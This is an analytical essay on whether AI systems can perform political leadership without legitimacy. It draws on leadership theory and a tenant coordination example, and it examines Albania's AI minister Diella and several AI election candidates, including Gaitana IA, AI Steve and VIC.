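# Can AI systems perform the functions of political leadership without legitimacy?

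## What political leadership consists of

Political leadership is the work of setting objectives for a group, coordinating the people who pursue them and overcoming the people who resist. Presidents, party leaders, union organisers, preachers and warlords all do this work. Most of them depend on legitimacy, which means, roughly, that other people accept their right to lead. AI systems now do parts of this work. Albania's government has given one the title of minister, companies use software to direct paid workers, and programs have negotiated with human players in strategy games. Cases like these provide some evidence about whether AI systems can do what political leaders do without the legitimacy that human leaders usually need, but the answer also depends on what counts as leading and what counts as legitimate.

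### The three functions

Scholars do not generally agree on a definition of leadership. In *Puzzles of Political Leadership*, the opening chapter of the Oxford handbook on the subject, 't Hart and Rhodes (2014) complain of too many definitions and too many theories in too many disciplines. Still, the definitions overlap a good deal when they describe what leaders do rather than what they are like.

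The first function of political leadership concerns objectives. According to *What it takes to lead*, the Harvard Gazette's account of a Harvard Kennedy School forum, the political theorist Nannerl Keohane said that leaders "define or clarify goals for a group" and mobilise its members' energies to pursue them. The group can be a seminar or a nation-state. The word "clarify" extends the definition to leaders who only put into words what members already half wanted.

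Robert Tucker's *Politics as Leadership* (1995, first published in 1981) divides the work more finely. A leader diagnoses a collective problem, prescribes a policy to deal with it, and mobilises support for both the diagnosis and the prescription. The distinction between diagnosing and prescribing matters for AI systems. A consultant whom a city council asks how to reduce traffic deaths may prescribe an excellent policy, but the council has already decided that traffic deaths are the problem.

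The second function is coordination. Randall Calvert argued in *Leadership and Its Basis in Problems of Social Coordination* (1992) that groups have leaders because members benefit from acting together, which requires them to settle on the same plan. If the situation never changed, they could choose a plan once and keep to it. But the problem keeps recurring in different forms, which makes it hard to solve with nobody in charge, so groups invent leaders and accept them. Calvert also concluded that a leader can serve the group's goals less than fully and still keep the job, because the group needs somebody to settle such matters. This slack gives the leader discretion, or "power".

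Opponents play little part in the first two functions. Tucker preferred Plato's idea of politics as leadership to the more familiar idea of politics as the exercise of power. But political objectives usually have losers, and some of them resist. Helms (2025), in *Twenty‐First Century Autocrats and Their Followers*, discusses a comparison by the political scientist Filipe Teles, in which democratic political leaders, unlike business leaders, tend to promote conflict and are not accepted by part of the public even at the start. The third function is therefore overcoming resistance, for which the standard source is the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. It can rest on guns, money,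 votes or charm.

A leader who faces no open revolt may still be thwarted by many small refusals. The historian James MacGregor Burns points out in *Leadership* (1978) that foot-dragging, quiet sabotage and stupidity continually frustrate even the worst despots. He tells of King Frederick William of Prussia, who had his son's friend beheaded and made the son watch. When the same king tried to drag his younger children out from under a table, their nurse stood in his way and went unpunished.

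### Leaders, wielders of power and people without office

Burns wanted to narrow the meaning of "leadership." In a 1977 article, *Wellsprings of Political Leadership*, he traced leadership to the wants, needs and aspirations of followers, which a leader helps to gratify and thereby raises. He concluded from this in his 1978 book that leaders are people who bargain with, persuade and engage their followers, and that people who get their way by manipulation and force only wield power. On this view, Hitler and Stalin were not leaders.

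Following somebody seems to involve some freedom to choose whom to follow, as Helms grants. A regime that coerces systematically can largely do without committed followers. Helms suggests that military officers in power tend to be rulers rather than leaders.

Most scholars nonetheless count tyrants as leaders. 't Hart and Rhodes object that calling Hitler, Stalin and Mao mere wielders of power overlooks how they communicated a vision and persuaded millions of people to comply with it or even share it, at great risk to those people's lives. In *Leadership*, her short essay on Burns's book, the leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman rejects the idea that such men were "a different species" from leaders. Keohane likewise said at Harvard that some effective leaders pursue horrific goals. Some individual careers also combine features of leadership and mere power-wielding. 't Hart and Rhodes cite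 Atatürk, who came to power without a democratic election but pursued goals that many people shared, and Indira Gandhi, who was elected but governed repressively.

The question of AI gives another reason to keep morality out of the definition. If leading means engaging willing followers in a common purpose, then "leadership without legitimacy" comes close to a contradiction, and no evidence about any AI system could bear on it. Defining leadership by its three functions leaves the question open to evidence. Similarly, a follower is anyone, human or AI, who acts on a leader's direction, for whatever reason. This includes the devoted party member, the courier who needs the money and the conscript who fears prison. Because these cases differ, we should ask why the followers followed in each one and give different answers different weight.

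Burns and his critics agree that a leader does not need a government post. Tucker distinguished "constituted" leaders, who hold an official position, from "non-constituted" ones, who do not. Kellerman, in *Constituted Leaders and Non-Constituted Leaders*, gives Tucker's examples of the second kind, Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and adds that such leaders find it harder to win a following at first but can go further once their followers trust them. 't Hart and Rhodes list the heads of trade unions, churches, social movements and even businesses, who lack the power of office but have numbers, money, ideas and moral authority.

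A person can also hold an office and lead nobody. 't Hart and Rhodes cite a test that the political scientist Fred Greenstein proposed in 1975, under which studying an individual politician makes sense only if that person had real room for choice and enough formal or informal resources to make a decisive difference to the outcome. A ceremonial president can fail this test while a union organiser passes it. The test is just as apt for an AI system with an impressive title, since the title is evidence about the people who gave it and may be no evidence of what the system does.

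### Agents that are not people

Gandhi led without holding office, and a leader may not have to be a person either. A leader has to be an agent of some kind, something that has goals and acts on them, and philosophers have a definition of agency that does not mention people.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for what he calls an intentional agent:

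- it has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs;
- it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals;
- it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List's example is a man who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions concern function, so anything that functions this way qualifies, whether or not it is conscious. To decide whether something functions this way, List draws on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is whether treating the thing as if it had beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well. This works for people and many animals, but not for a volcano, whose behaviour physics predicts better.

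Some organisations can also be explained by treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as a single actor that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit that model better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a strategic game. List argues that if the best available explanations of such bodies have to treat them as agents, we have provisional grounds for believing that they are agents. But in his view, the pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, who coordinate but remain separate agents.

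So non-human agents have set objectives and given orders for centuries, but how far this precedent extends is less clear. List writes in *Group agency and social ontology* that he and the philosopher Philip Pettit, in their book on group agency, insist that it has "individualistic" foundations. Firms and states are made up of people. A state acts through clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse. An AI system has no members in that sense, although it depends on the people who build it, run it and keep its power on. The example of states therefore supports the idea that a leader need not be human, but not the idea that such a leader could manage without human cooperation, because no state ever has.

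Weber would have resisted this argument, because he defined action as behaviour to which the acting individual attaches a subjective meaning, and thought a machine intelligible only through the purposes people had in making and using it. On that view, an AI system that moves a crowd is an instrument, and the leader is whoever directs it. The functional definition lets us check this assumption case by case, by looking for the person who chose the goal, but does not refute it. If there is such a person and the system only carried out their choice, Weber's description fits.

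List separates intentional agency from moral agency, which demands more, so calling a system an agent does not settle whether it can bear blame. The AI industry also uses "AI agent" more narrowly, to mean an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its own between instructions. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is not an AI agent in this sense, though it may still influence a great many people.

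### Power, authority and legitimacy

Weber considered his own concept of power too broad for most purposes, since almost any quality or circumstance might put somebody in a position to impose their will. He wanted a more precise concept, authority, for cases where one party commands and others obey. In his example, a big bank's strong market position lets it dictate terms to smaller banks, which gives it power over them but not authority. It would have authority if its managers gave the smaller banks orders, claimed that the banks must obey whatever the orders contained, could expect them to do so, and supervised the result. He conceded that there is no sharp line between market power and authority in practice. Software that sets a driver's pay and also tells the driver where to go next falls somewhere between them.

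Authority is a standing to give directions that others treat as a reason to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists call this reason content-independent, meaning that it comes from who issued the directive and in what form, and would still exist if the directive were different. A driver keeps to a speed limit of 55 because the legislature set it, and would have kept to 50 for the same reason. Someone who acts on a suggestion because it is good is not obeying anyone.

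The encyclopedia also distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe, as a doctor's diagnosis does. People who ask a chatbot about a tax proposal and accept its answer treat it as a theoretical authority. The answer may change how they vote, so a chatbot can have significant political influence without commanding anyone.

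Legitimacy has two senses that are often confused. A ruler or rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense when people believe it has the right to be obeyed, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right, whatever people believe. Surveys and behaviour can show whether people hold this belief but not whether it is true, since propaganda can create belief in a regime and rumour can destroy belief in a fair court.

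Weber worked with the descriptive sense. He thought that people obey for all sorts of reasons, including habit, affection for the ruler, ideals and material advantage. Some only pretend loyalty because it pays, and some submit because they are helpless. But he judged that custom, advantage, affection and ideals, even taken together, make too unreliable a foundation for a system of rule, and that a belief in legitimacy normally has to come on top. (Whether rule can last without it is a separate dispute.) He found three grounds on which people hold the belief:

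- Legal: people believe in the legality of a body of rules, and in the right of those who hold office under the rules to issue commands. They owe obedience to the impersonal order, and to an official only within the scope of the office.
- Traditional: people believe in the sanctity of very old customs and in the status of the person whom custom puts in charge. They owe loyalty to that person, whom tradition also binds.
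- Charismatic: people are devoted to an individual whom they regard as having exceptional powers or an exemplary character. It makes no difference whether the leader really has them. But if the leader fails for long, and above all if followers stop benefiting, the devotion tends to go.

Weber expected real cases to mix the three grounds of legitimacy. An AI system would struggle to gain legitimacy from tradition because it is new. Charisma is harder to rule out. Weber ties it to "an individual personality", which seems to exclude a program, but he also makes it depend entirely on how followers regard the leader, and people can regard a program as extraordinary. The legal ground is the easiest for an AI system to meet. If people obey the office and the rules behind it, a recognised institution can in principle put a machine in the office, and people's acceptance of the institution can extend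 to the machine. We can call this delegated legitimacy, meaning the acceptance an AI system has because a recognised human institution appointed it or uses it. A system with delegated legitimacy has not shown that it can do without legitimacy, because it relies on the institution's.

Philosophers mostly care about the normative sense, and they disagree about what confers the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys the main answers. John Locke required the consent of the governed. Thomas Hobbes required only that the sovereign protect them, so in his view any effective ruler is also legitimate. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate over a person if that person is likely to do better at what they already have reason to do by accepting its directives as binding than by judging alone. Raz's test seems the easiest for an AI system to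 meet, because it depends on results and not on who or what gives the directive. Under Locke's, a competent system that nobody agreed to would have no right to rule.

David Beetham's criticism of Weber falls between the two senses. In Beetham's view, a power relationship is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their own beliefs, and believing it legitimate is not enough. The difference could matter for an AI system, because people might go along with an automated official for years and then discover, when asked, that none of their beliefs about who should govern them support the arrangement.

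### When an announcement is enough

How much of this a leader needs depends on the kind of problem the group has. A small example with illustrative numbers shows the difference.

Ten tenants can each join a legal claim against their landlord. Joining costs 2. If at least six join, the claim succeeds and each tenant who joined receives 5. If fewer join, it fails. Tenants who stay out pay nothing and get nothing. A tenant who joins therefore gains 3 if the claim succeeds and loses 2 if it fails.

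Let p be the probability a tenant assigns to at least five of the other nine joining. The tenant's expected gain from joining is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is zero when p is 0.4. The tenant therefore joins if p is at least 0.4 and stays out otherwise.

Suppose that everyone puts p at 0.3. Joining has an expected value of −0.5, so nobody joins and the claim fails, which confirms their pessimism. Then an organiser announces at a meeting that the tenants are going ahead on Monday. If this lifts the shared expectation to 0.5, joining is worth +0.5, all ten join, and each comes out 3 ahead. The organiser has not paid or threatened anyone, and the payoffs are unchanged. The shift in opinion can also be small. If each tenant thinks the other nine decide independently, p rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the estimated chance of any one neighbour joining rises from about 42% to 50%.

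Politics often involves coordination problems, in which people want to act together but each will act only if they expect enough others to. *Leading the party* (Dewan and Myatt, 2007) models activists whose party can succeed only if a critical mass of them backs a single policy. In *The qualities of leadership* (Dewan and Myatt, 2008), followers want to choose the best action and also to do what everyone else does. They learn about their situation and about each other's likely moves by listening to leaders.

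The example also has Calvert's slack. Once all ten tenants are sure that the rest will join, each would join for any payout above 2, so the organiser could keep 2 of each tenant's 5 and the claim would still go ahead.

The organiser does need people to believe the announcement, and to believe that their neighbours believe it. Laboratory evidence supports this. In *Leadership and Credibility in N-Person Coordination Games*, Wilson and Rhodes (1997) had groups of four play one-shot coordination games in which a leader could send the others a signal. The signal was crucial for getting followers to coordinate, but it helped markedly less when they were unsure what type of leader they had. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which only the leader had information about the returns. The leader could recommend investing at no cost, and often stood to gain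 more from investment than the followers did. Leaders protected their credibility by not recommending some investments that might have been profitable. Such credibility falls short of legitimacy, because the tenants can believe the organiser without thinking that the organiser has any right to direct them.

Other problems cannot be solved by an announcement. Suppose the same ten tenants want to repair a shared roof, and every 10 that a tenant contributes produces a benefit of 4 for each of them, including the contributor. If all ten contribute 10, each receives 40 and is 30 better off. But a tenant who contributes 10 gets only 4 of it back, a net loss of 6 however many others contribute. If the other nine contribute, a tenant who doesn't is 36 better off instead of 30. Economists call the roof a public good, and the tenants have a collective action problem because each does better by leaving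 the repair to the others, even though all gain if all contribute.

| What a tenant expects of the others | Gain from joining the claim | Gain from giving to the roof |
|---|---|---|
| No one else takes part | −2 | −6 |
| A 0.3 chance that enough others join the claim | −0.5 | −6 |
| A 0.5 chance that enough others join the claim | +0.5 | −6 |
| Everyone else takes part | +3 | −6 |

As expectations change down the table, the sign changes in the middle column, but nothing changes in the last. Announcements about the roof therefore won't get self-interested tenants to pay. For that, the organiser needs a reward or penalty worth at least 6 to each of them (at exactly 6 they are indifferent). If she catches only half of those who fail to pay, the fine has to be at least 12.

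Somebody also has to collect the fine. In Weber's account, a ruler who commands many people normally needs a staff, and the staff need a reason to obey too. Weber thought that pay alone makes the bond between ruler and staff relatively unstable. Legitimacy is a cheaper way to close the gap of 6, because a tenant who believes that the tenants' association has the right to levy a charge may simply pay it.

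Leading therefore requires different things in different situations. An AI system that only has to change people's expectations may need only to be widely heard and believed. One that has to make people accept a loss needs money, a means of punishment or a sense of duty among its followers, and it may have to get any of these from humans. Formal work on leadership has dealt much more with coordination than with coercion, so evidence on coercion, the harder problem, has to come more from cases.

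### Four questions for every case

1. Who chose the goal? If a person or company set it and the system worked out the means, the system has prescribed without diagnosing. The system comes closer to performing the first function where it picked the goal itself, or turned a vague instruction into a definite objective that nobody had specified.
2. Who followed, and why? The followers may be citizens, workers, players in an experiment or other AI systems. They may have followed out of habit, for pay, from fear, because the advice seemed good, because they expected others to follow, or because they thought the leader had a right to direct them. Only the last of these is descriptive legitimacy.
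3. What resistance was there, and what overcame it? A system that met no opponents has not shown that it can deal with any. Where there was resistance and it gave way, the thing to find out is whether the system's own persuasion, money or penalties did it, or whether a court, an employer or a police force stood behind the system.
4. Whose legitimacy did the arrangement rest on? It may have been the system's own, or delegated by a government, a company or the researchers who ran the experiment. If people would have stopped complying once that institution withdrew its backing, the legitimacy belonged to the institution.

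## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. The system, Diella, had spent the previous eight months helping people find services on a government website. Because a recognised government has backed Diella openly, the case is a fair test of delegated legitimacy, the idea that official backing is enough to make an AI system a political leader.

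### From help desk to cabinet

Albanians can use hundreds of public services through e-Albania, an online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs the portal and introduced Diella there as a virtual assistant on 19 January 2025. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's language models run on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide the assistant's responses. A later version added an animated woman in traditional Albanian dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha.

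According to the Albanian Government's official profile of Diella, it had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, or roughly 4,000 a day, and 36,000 documents had carried its digital seal. The portal's existing software still generated the documents.

Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his new cabinet, including the AI minister Diella, on 11 September 2025. Diella's main task would be public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, usually through tenders in which companies compete for a contract. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Anticor.world (2025) describes the most ambitious version of the plan, in which Diella would determine the winner of every public tender. The government planned to hand over these decisions step by step. In October, Rama said Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament.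 It is unclear whether any of them have gone into service.

### What the decree did

President Bajram Begaj named sixteen ministers by decree that September, and Diella was not among them. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* traces the omission to an earlier decree, of 12 September, which appointed Rama prime minister and, in Article 2, made him responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". English versions of that decree differ over whether he was to establish a "virtual minister" (Manila Bulletin, 2025) or a "ministry" (Euronews Albania). Under either wording, the decree gave powers and duties only to Rama, not to the software.

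According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no constitutional basis, because an algorithm cannot be accountable to citizens as a minister is. So Diella has no vote in cabinet, and Rama would have to answer for any disastrous contract that resulted from its advice.

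Human ministers hold the portfolios that Diella's work would affect. Adea Pirdeni is minister of state for public administration and anti-corruption, and Delina Ibrahimaj is minister of economy and innovation. Ibrahimaj later announced the timetable for using AI in procurement.

### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

The new government went before parliament on 18 September 2025. Rama used part of his time to show a video in which the avatar, in a synthetic voice, asked members to judge it "not by my origin, but by my function". The avatar also answered the constitutional objection by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

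Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker halted the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition did not vote, and 82 Socialist members then approved the government. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's parliamentary group, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a virtual façade for government theft.

The protest was only partly about artificial intelligence. The Democrats had not accepted the official results of the May election, so they already denied that Rama's majority had the right to appoint anybody. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, argued to DW that the avatar suited Rama because the opposition ended up debating Diella instead of the government's legitimacy and programme. That is plausible, although the opposition also missed the chance for that debate because it chose to disrupt the session.

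The Democratic Party's leader, Sali Berisha, promised a constitutional challenge. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that he wanted the Constitutional Court to examine both the president's decree and a change to parliament's rules that the majority had passed alone. The court does not seem to have ruled on the decree itself. A challenge would have faced an obstacle, since the decree did not formally appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers.

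### Whether Diella has ever decided a tender

Diella, Albania's AI minister, had almost certainly not taken on a real decision-making role by late 2026. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had one, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj described it as "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Semanaj said there was still no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026 IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described the tender work as something Diella would do eventually, with details of its oversight yet to come.

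These outside observers could have missed something, so the government's own account is better evidence. In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement in a speech that the government's press office, the Media and Information Agency, published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was "preparing" to offer algorithmic solutions for each step of the process. According to the agency's summary, technology will support every step, but humans will still make the decisions. If Diella had already decided a tender, the government would very likely have announced it, because it had promised the world incorruptible tenders.

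Ibrahimaj's timetable also indicates that AI was not yet in use in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports that the minister promised in October 2026 that its use would begin that autumn. The government's version, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of the following year.

The planned role has also become clearer, and it is smaller than the early publicity implied. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Diella would help draft the terms of reference (the document that defines what the government wants to buy), specify who is eligible to bid, set price limits and check that bidders' paperwork is complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official. In his November speech, though, Rama said Diella would supervise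 both the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, so it is unclear whether Diella or the experts will do the checking.

### The case for automating procurement

Rama made his most concrete argument for Diella in a speech at the justice ministry, which the Albanian Government published. He identified two points at which corruption enters a tender. The first is the terms of reference, which an official can write so that only a favoured company qualifies. He gave the example of a tunnel contract, from before his party took office in 2013, that required bidders to have experience with musical systems. Diella was supposed to make such tailoring impossible. The second is the mass of documents that companies submit, which the government would make public.

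The first part of this seems right. Corrupt officials need discretion, and a system that drafts requirements from a common standard, or flags unusual ones, leaves them less of it. Honest companies could gain too. In the November speech, Rama said that each business would have a virtual file drawing on more than 40 public registers, so nobody would have to collect certificates from one office to hand in at another. This would be an improvement even if Diella never judged a bid.

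Rama also defended Albania's procurement record. Procedures without prior publication, in which officials negotiate directly with a supplier, fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. By his figures, 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder in 2025, against 32.3% in the European Union. He compared procurement scandals to a botched operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

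But these figures do little to support the case for an AI minister. The improvements came before Diella had any role in tenders, so if they are real, they are due to human officials and ordinary legal reform. The figures also measure the form of a tender more than whether it was honestly run. A tender with three bidders counts as competitive even if an official has fixed the winner in advance or somebody has threatened the other two.

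### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, under house arrest. According to Tirana Times, the court's measures covered eight people, and prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's procurement. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that prosecutors were examining twelve tenders with suspected predetermined outcomes, mostly high-value contracts linked to maintaining servers that key state bodies use.

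IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the allegations include kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026, prosecutors had brought charges but no indictments, and the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

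If the allegations are true, they show a limit to Rama's plan. Software that compares documents can detect an absurd eligibility rule. It would have much more trouble detecting that a bidder withdrew an appeal because of a death threat, since the file would record only the withdrawal. Whoever maintains Diella can presumably change its instructions or its data, so automation may shift discretion from procurement officers to the agency in charge of the system. In DW's report, Semanaj complained that outsiders did not know what data Diella relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it.

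### The charge that Diella is a façade

The milder criticism is that Diella has a title but no job, and the evidence supports it. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decisions, concluded that the system was "not really part of the government". AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* places Rama among many men who claimed to be replacing or improving politicians with AI, most of them by running a machine for election. The title has nonetheless brought prestige. In February 2026, while Diella was still working as a chatbot, the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave it an award for forward-looking innovation, selecting it from more than 1,500 submissions.

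Bisha, whose face the avatar uses, sued the government in early 2026, saying that her December 2024 contract licensed her image and voice for one year and only for the e-Albania assistant. Shehu reports that Bisha is seeking €1 million in damages and that strangers have addressed her as "Minister Diella". The government says the claim has no basis.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, makes the harsher charge that the government created Diella as a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle funds. This goes beyond the published allegations. Prosecutors accuse people at the agency that built Diella, but that is weak evidence about why it was created, and good publicity would have been an obvious motive for the prime minister without any such plan. The investigation was still a considerable embarrassment. On the minister's first anniversary, ABC Color's *Escándalo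 de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony that its makers were under investigation for rigging tenders.

### An office without the work

Diella has done very little of what the three functions of political leadership involve. People set its objectives. Rama decided that corruption in tenders was the problem and that AI was part of the remedy, and ministers decided when to begin. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the avatar presented the new procurement model in a video message in November 2026. There is no sign that the system had any part in choosing that policy.

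Diella has something like followers, since thousands of people a day have used it to navigate government services. A citizen who asks which form to file, and then files it, follows Diella's guidance because it is probably right, as they would follow a sign in a town hall. This is a modest theoretical authority, and Diella does not bring these people together around a plan. There is also no evidence that a civil servant or a company has taken an order from it.

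The avatar provoked some resistance but didn't overcome any. The government got through parliament on the votes of 82 Socialist members. If Fuga is right that the spectacle distracted the opposition from harder questions, then Diella was useful against Rama's opponents, but as an instrument in Weber's sense, which Rama chose and directed.

Diella does have delegated legitimacy, though not in everyone's eyes. People who thought Rama was entitled to form a government could accept the new minister as one of his decisions. The Democrats, who rejected the election, had no such reason to accept it. After the appointment, Diella's standing also depended on AKSHI, the agency that ran it. Mark Marku, a media scholar, told Shehu that the allegations against AKSHI inevitably affect how credible Diella looks, even though nobody has made allegations about the system itself.

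Official backing gave Diella a title and an audience, but Rama remained legally responsible and human officials still made the decisions. Delegated legitimacy was therefore not enough to make Diella a leader. The case does not show whether an AI needs legitimacy to lead.

The new procurement system could change part of this assessment. If human experts review every recommendation but approve nearly all of them, Diella will in practice be directing public spending, whatever the constitution requires of ministers. The government has promised to make the system's decisions auditable. If it publishes the records, outsiders could count how often the experts overrule Diella and check whether they do so when its recommendation would go against a powerful bidder.

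## AI candidates in elections

One politician gave Albania's AI minister its title. An AI system that won an election would have a much better claim to legitimacy, because voters would have chosen it. At least five campaigns since 2018 have put an AI system forward for election. None has won, and all relied on a human stand-in, a person who legally holds a candidacy, office or contract while an AI system supposedly makes the decisions.

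### Gaitana IA

Gaitana IA was on the ballot in Colombia's congressional elections on 8 March 2026 ("IA" is the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence). Gaitana is an avatar of a blue-skinned woman with a robotic voice. Its creators named it after a legendary Indigenous resistance leader and gave it a platform of environmental protection and animal rights. Acosta (2026) reports in *Gaitana IA* that it ran for Indigenous seats in the Senate and the House of Representatives and won neither. It received under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat.

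Colombian law does not let a non-human register as a candidate, so the electoral authorities approved two people to take any seats that Gaitana won. Carlos Redondo Rincón, a mechatronics engineer from the Zenú community on the Caribbean coast, ran for the Senate. Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera-Katío people, ran for the House. In *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, Lozada and Chandran call Gaitana the "digital representation" of these two candidates.

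Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* describes how Gaitana was supposed to vote on a bill:

1. The software would condense the bill for the platform's members, turning 200 pages, for example, into five infographics.
2. Members would give their opinions online.
3. The software would sort the opinions into "yes" and "no" and count them.
4. Whichever side had more than half would determine the vote in Congress.

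Members could also propose their own topics, such as healthcare or women's rights. Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Acosta that at least 100 people would have to approve any decision, to protect against corruption. Aase argued that somebody might manipulate one person but could not manipulate a hundred without knowing who they were.

This seems right about bribes and threats, which need a target. But a misleading summary reaches every member at once. Suppose a bill subsidises fishing nets and also closes part of the coast to small boats. If the infographics mention only the nets, members may approve the bill by a wide margin in an honest count. Aase said the platform used a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. That would protect recorded opinions but wouldn't make the summaries fairer. Anonymity might even help a manipulator who opened a hundred accounts, unless the platform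 checked who its members were.

The threshold of 100 is also low for a platform that, according to Ynetnews, had more than 10,000 members. On a bill that few people read because it was dull, 1% of members could be enough. The election result also looks odd given the membership figure, because at least 70% of members did not vote for Gaitana, even if all of its votes came from members. Some were presumably too young to vote, but joining the platform evidently required little commitment.

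Aase denies that an AI was ever going to Congress, and told Acosta that "they are humans leading the project". In this account, young Zenú people aged 14 to 25 developed Gaitana as a consensus tool. They modelled it on their community's own practice, in which men, women and young people sit around tables to discuss a subject such as local fishing. Aase also said that Gaitana is "participatory" and not generative, so it organises what users submit and does not compose answers as ChatGPT does. (Somebody or something would still have had to compose the infographics.)

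It is less clear how much freedom the two humans would have kept. Ynetnews reports that they agreed to follow Gaitana's directives, but according to Aase the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws" once members had reached a consensus. Either way, the objectives would have come from the members. Gaitana would have coordinated them by turning thousands of opinions into one position that the whole group could see. A show of hands also does this, so coordination of this kind would not alone make Gaitana a leader.

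### Tama, Denmark and Brighton

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018. The campaign presented a humanoid robot as the candidate and promised that AI would listen to citizens' requests and evaluate them. Matsuda came third with about 4,000 votes.

The philosopher and artist Asker Bryld Staunæs founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. The party wanted to represent the fifth of Danes who do not vote, and it used machine learning to derive its programme from texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970. The programme included a universal basic income, along with policies that contradicted each other. In one respect Leader Lars came closer to setting objectives than Gaitana did, because nobody had specified those policies in advance, although people had chosen the texts. The party never collected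 enough signatures to stand in the 2022 general election.

In Britain's July 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve, an avatar that constituents could question at any hour. If elected, Endacott would have sat in Parliament and voted as the system's users directed. He finished last, with 179 votes.

### VIC and the law in Wyoming

VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a chatbot that Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Miller ran for mayor in 2024 and promised to be VIC's "meat avatar", carrying out its decisions. He told WRTV that a recent city council meeting had 422 pages of supporting documents. VIC would read all of them and decide how the mayor voted.

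OpenAI cut off VIC's access in June 2024 because its terms did not allow political campaigning. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that Miller quickly assembled a second version on the same service, and that it worked identically. He had also said that he could move to an open model from Meta. In the August primary he received 327 of 11,036 votes, or about 3%. The campaign outlived the system that it presented as the real candidate, but VIC could not have continued if Miller had withdrawn.

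Officials in Wyoming agreed that only a person could be a candidate, but they disagreed about whether Miller's filing broke that rule. Chuck Gray, the secretary of state, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector and therefore a real person. A local clerk had already certified the application and declined to reverse the decision. Wake Up Wyoming paraphrases the clerk as arguing that the AI could do nothing without the person behind it. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) states that Miller would appear on the ballot under his own name and that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter.

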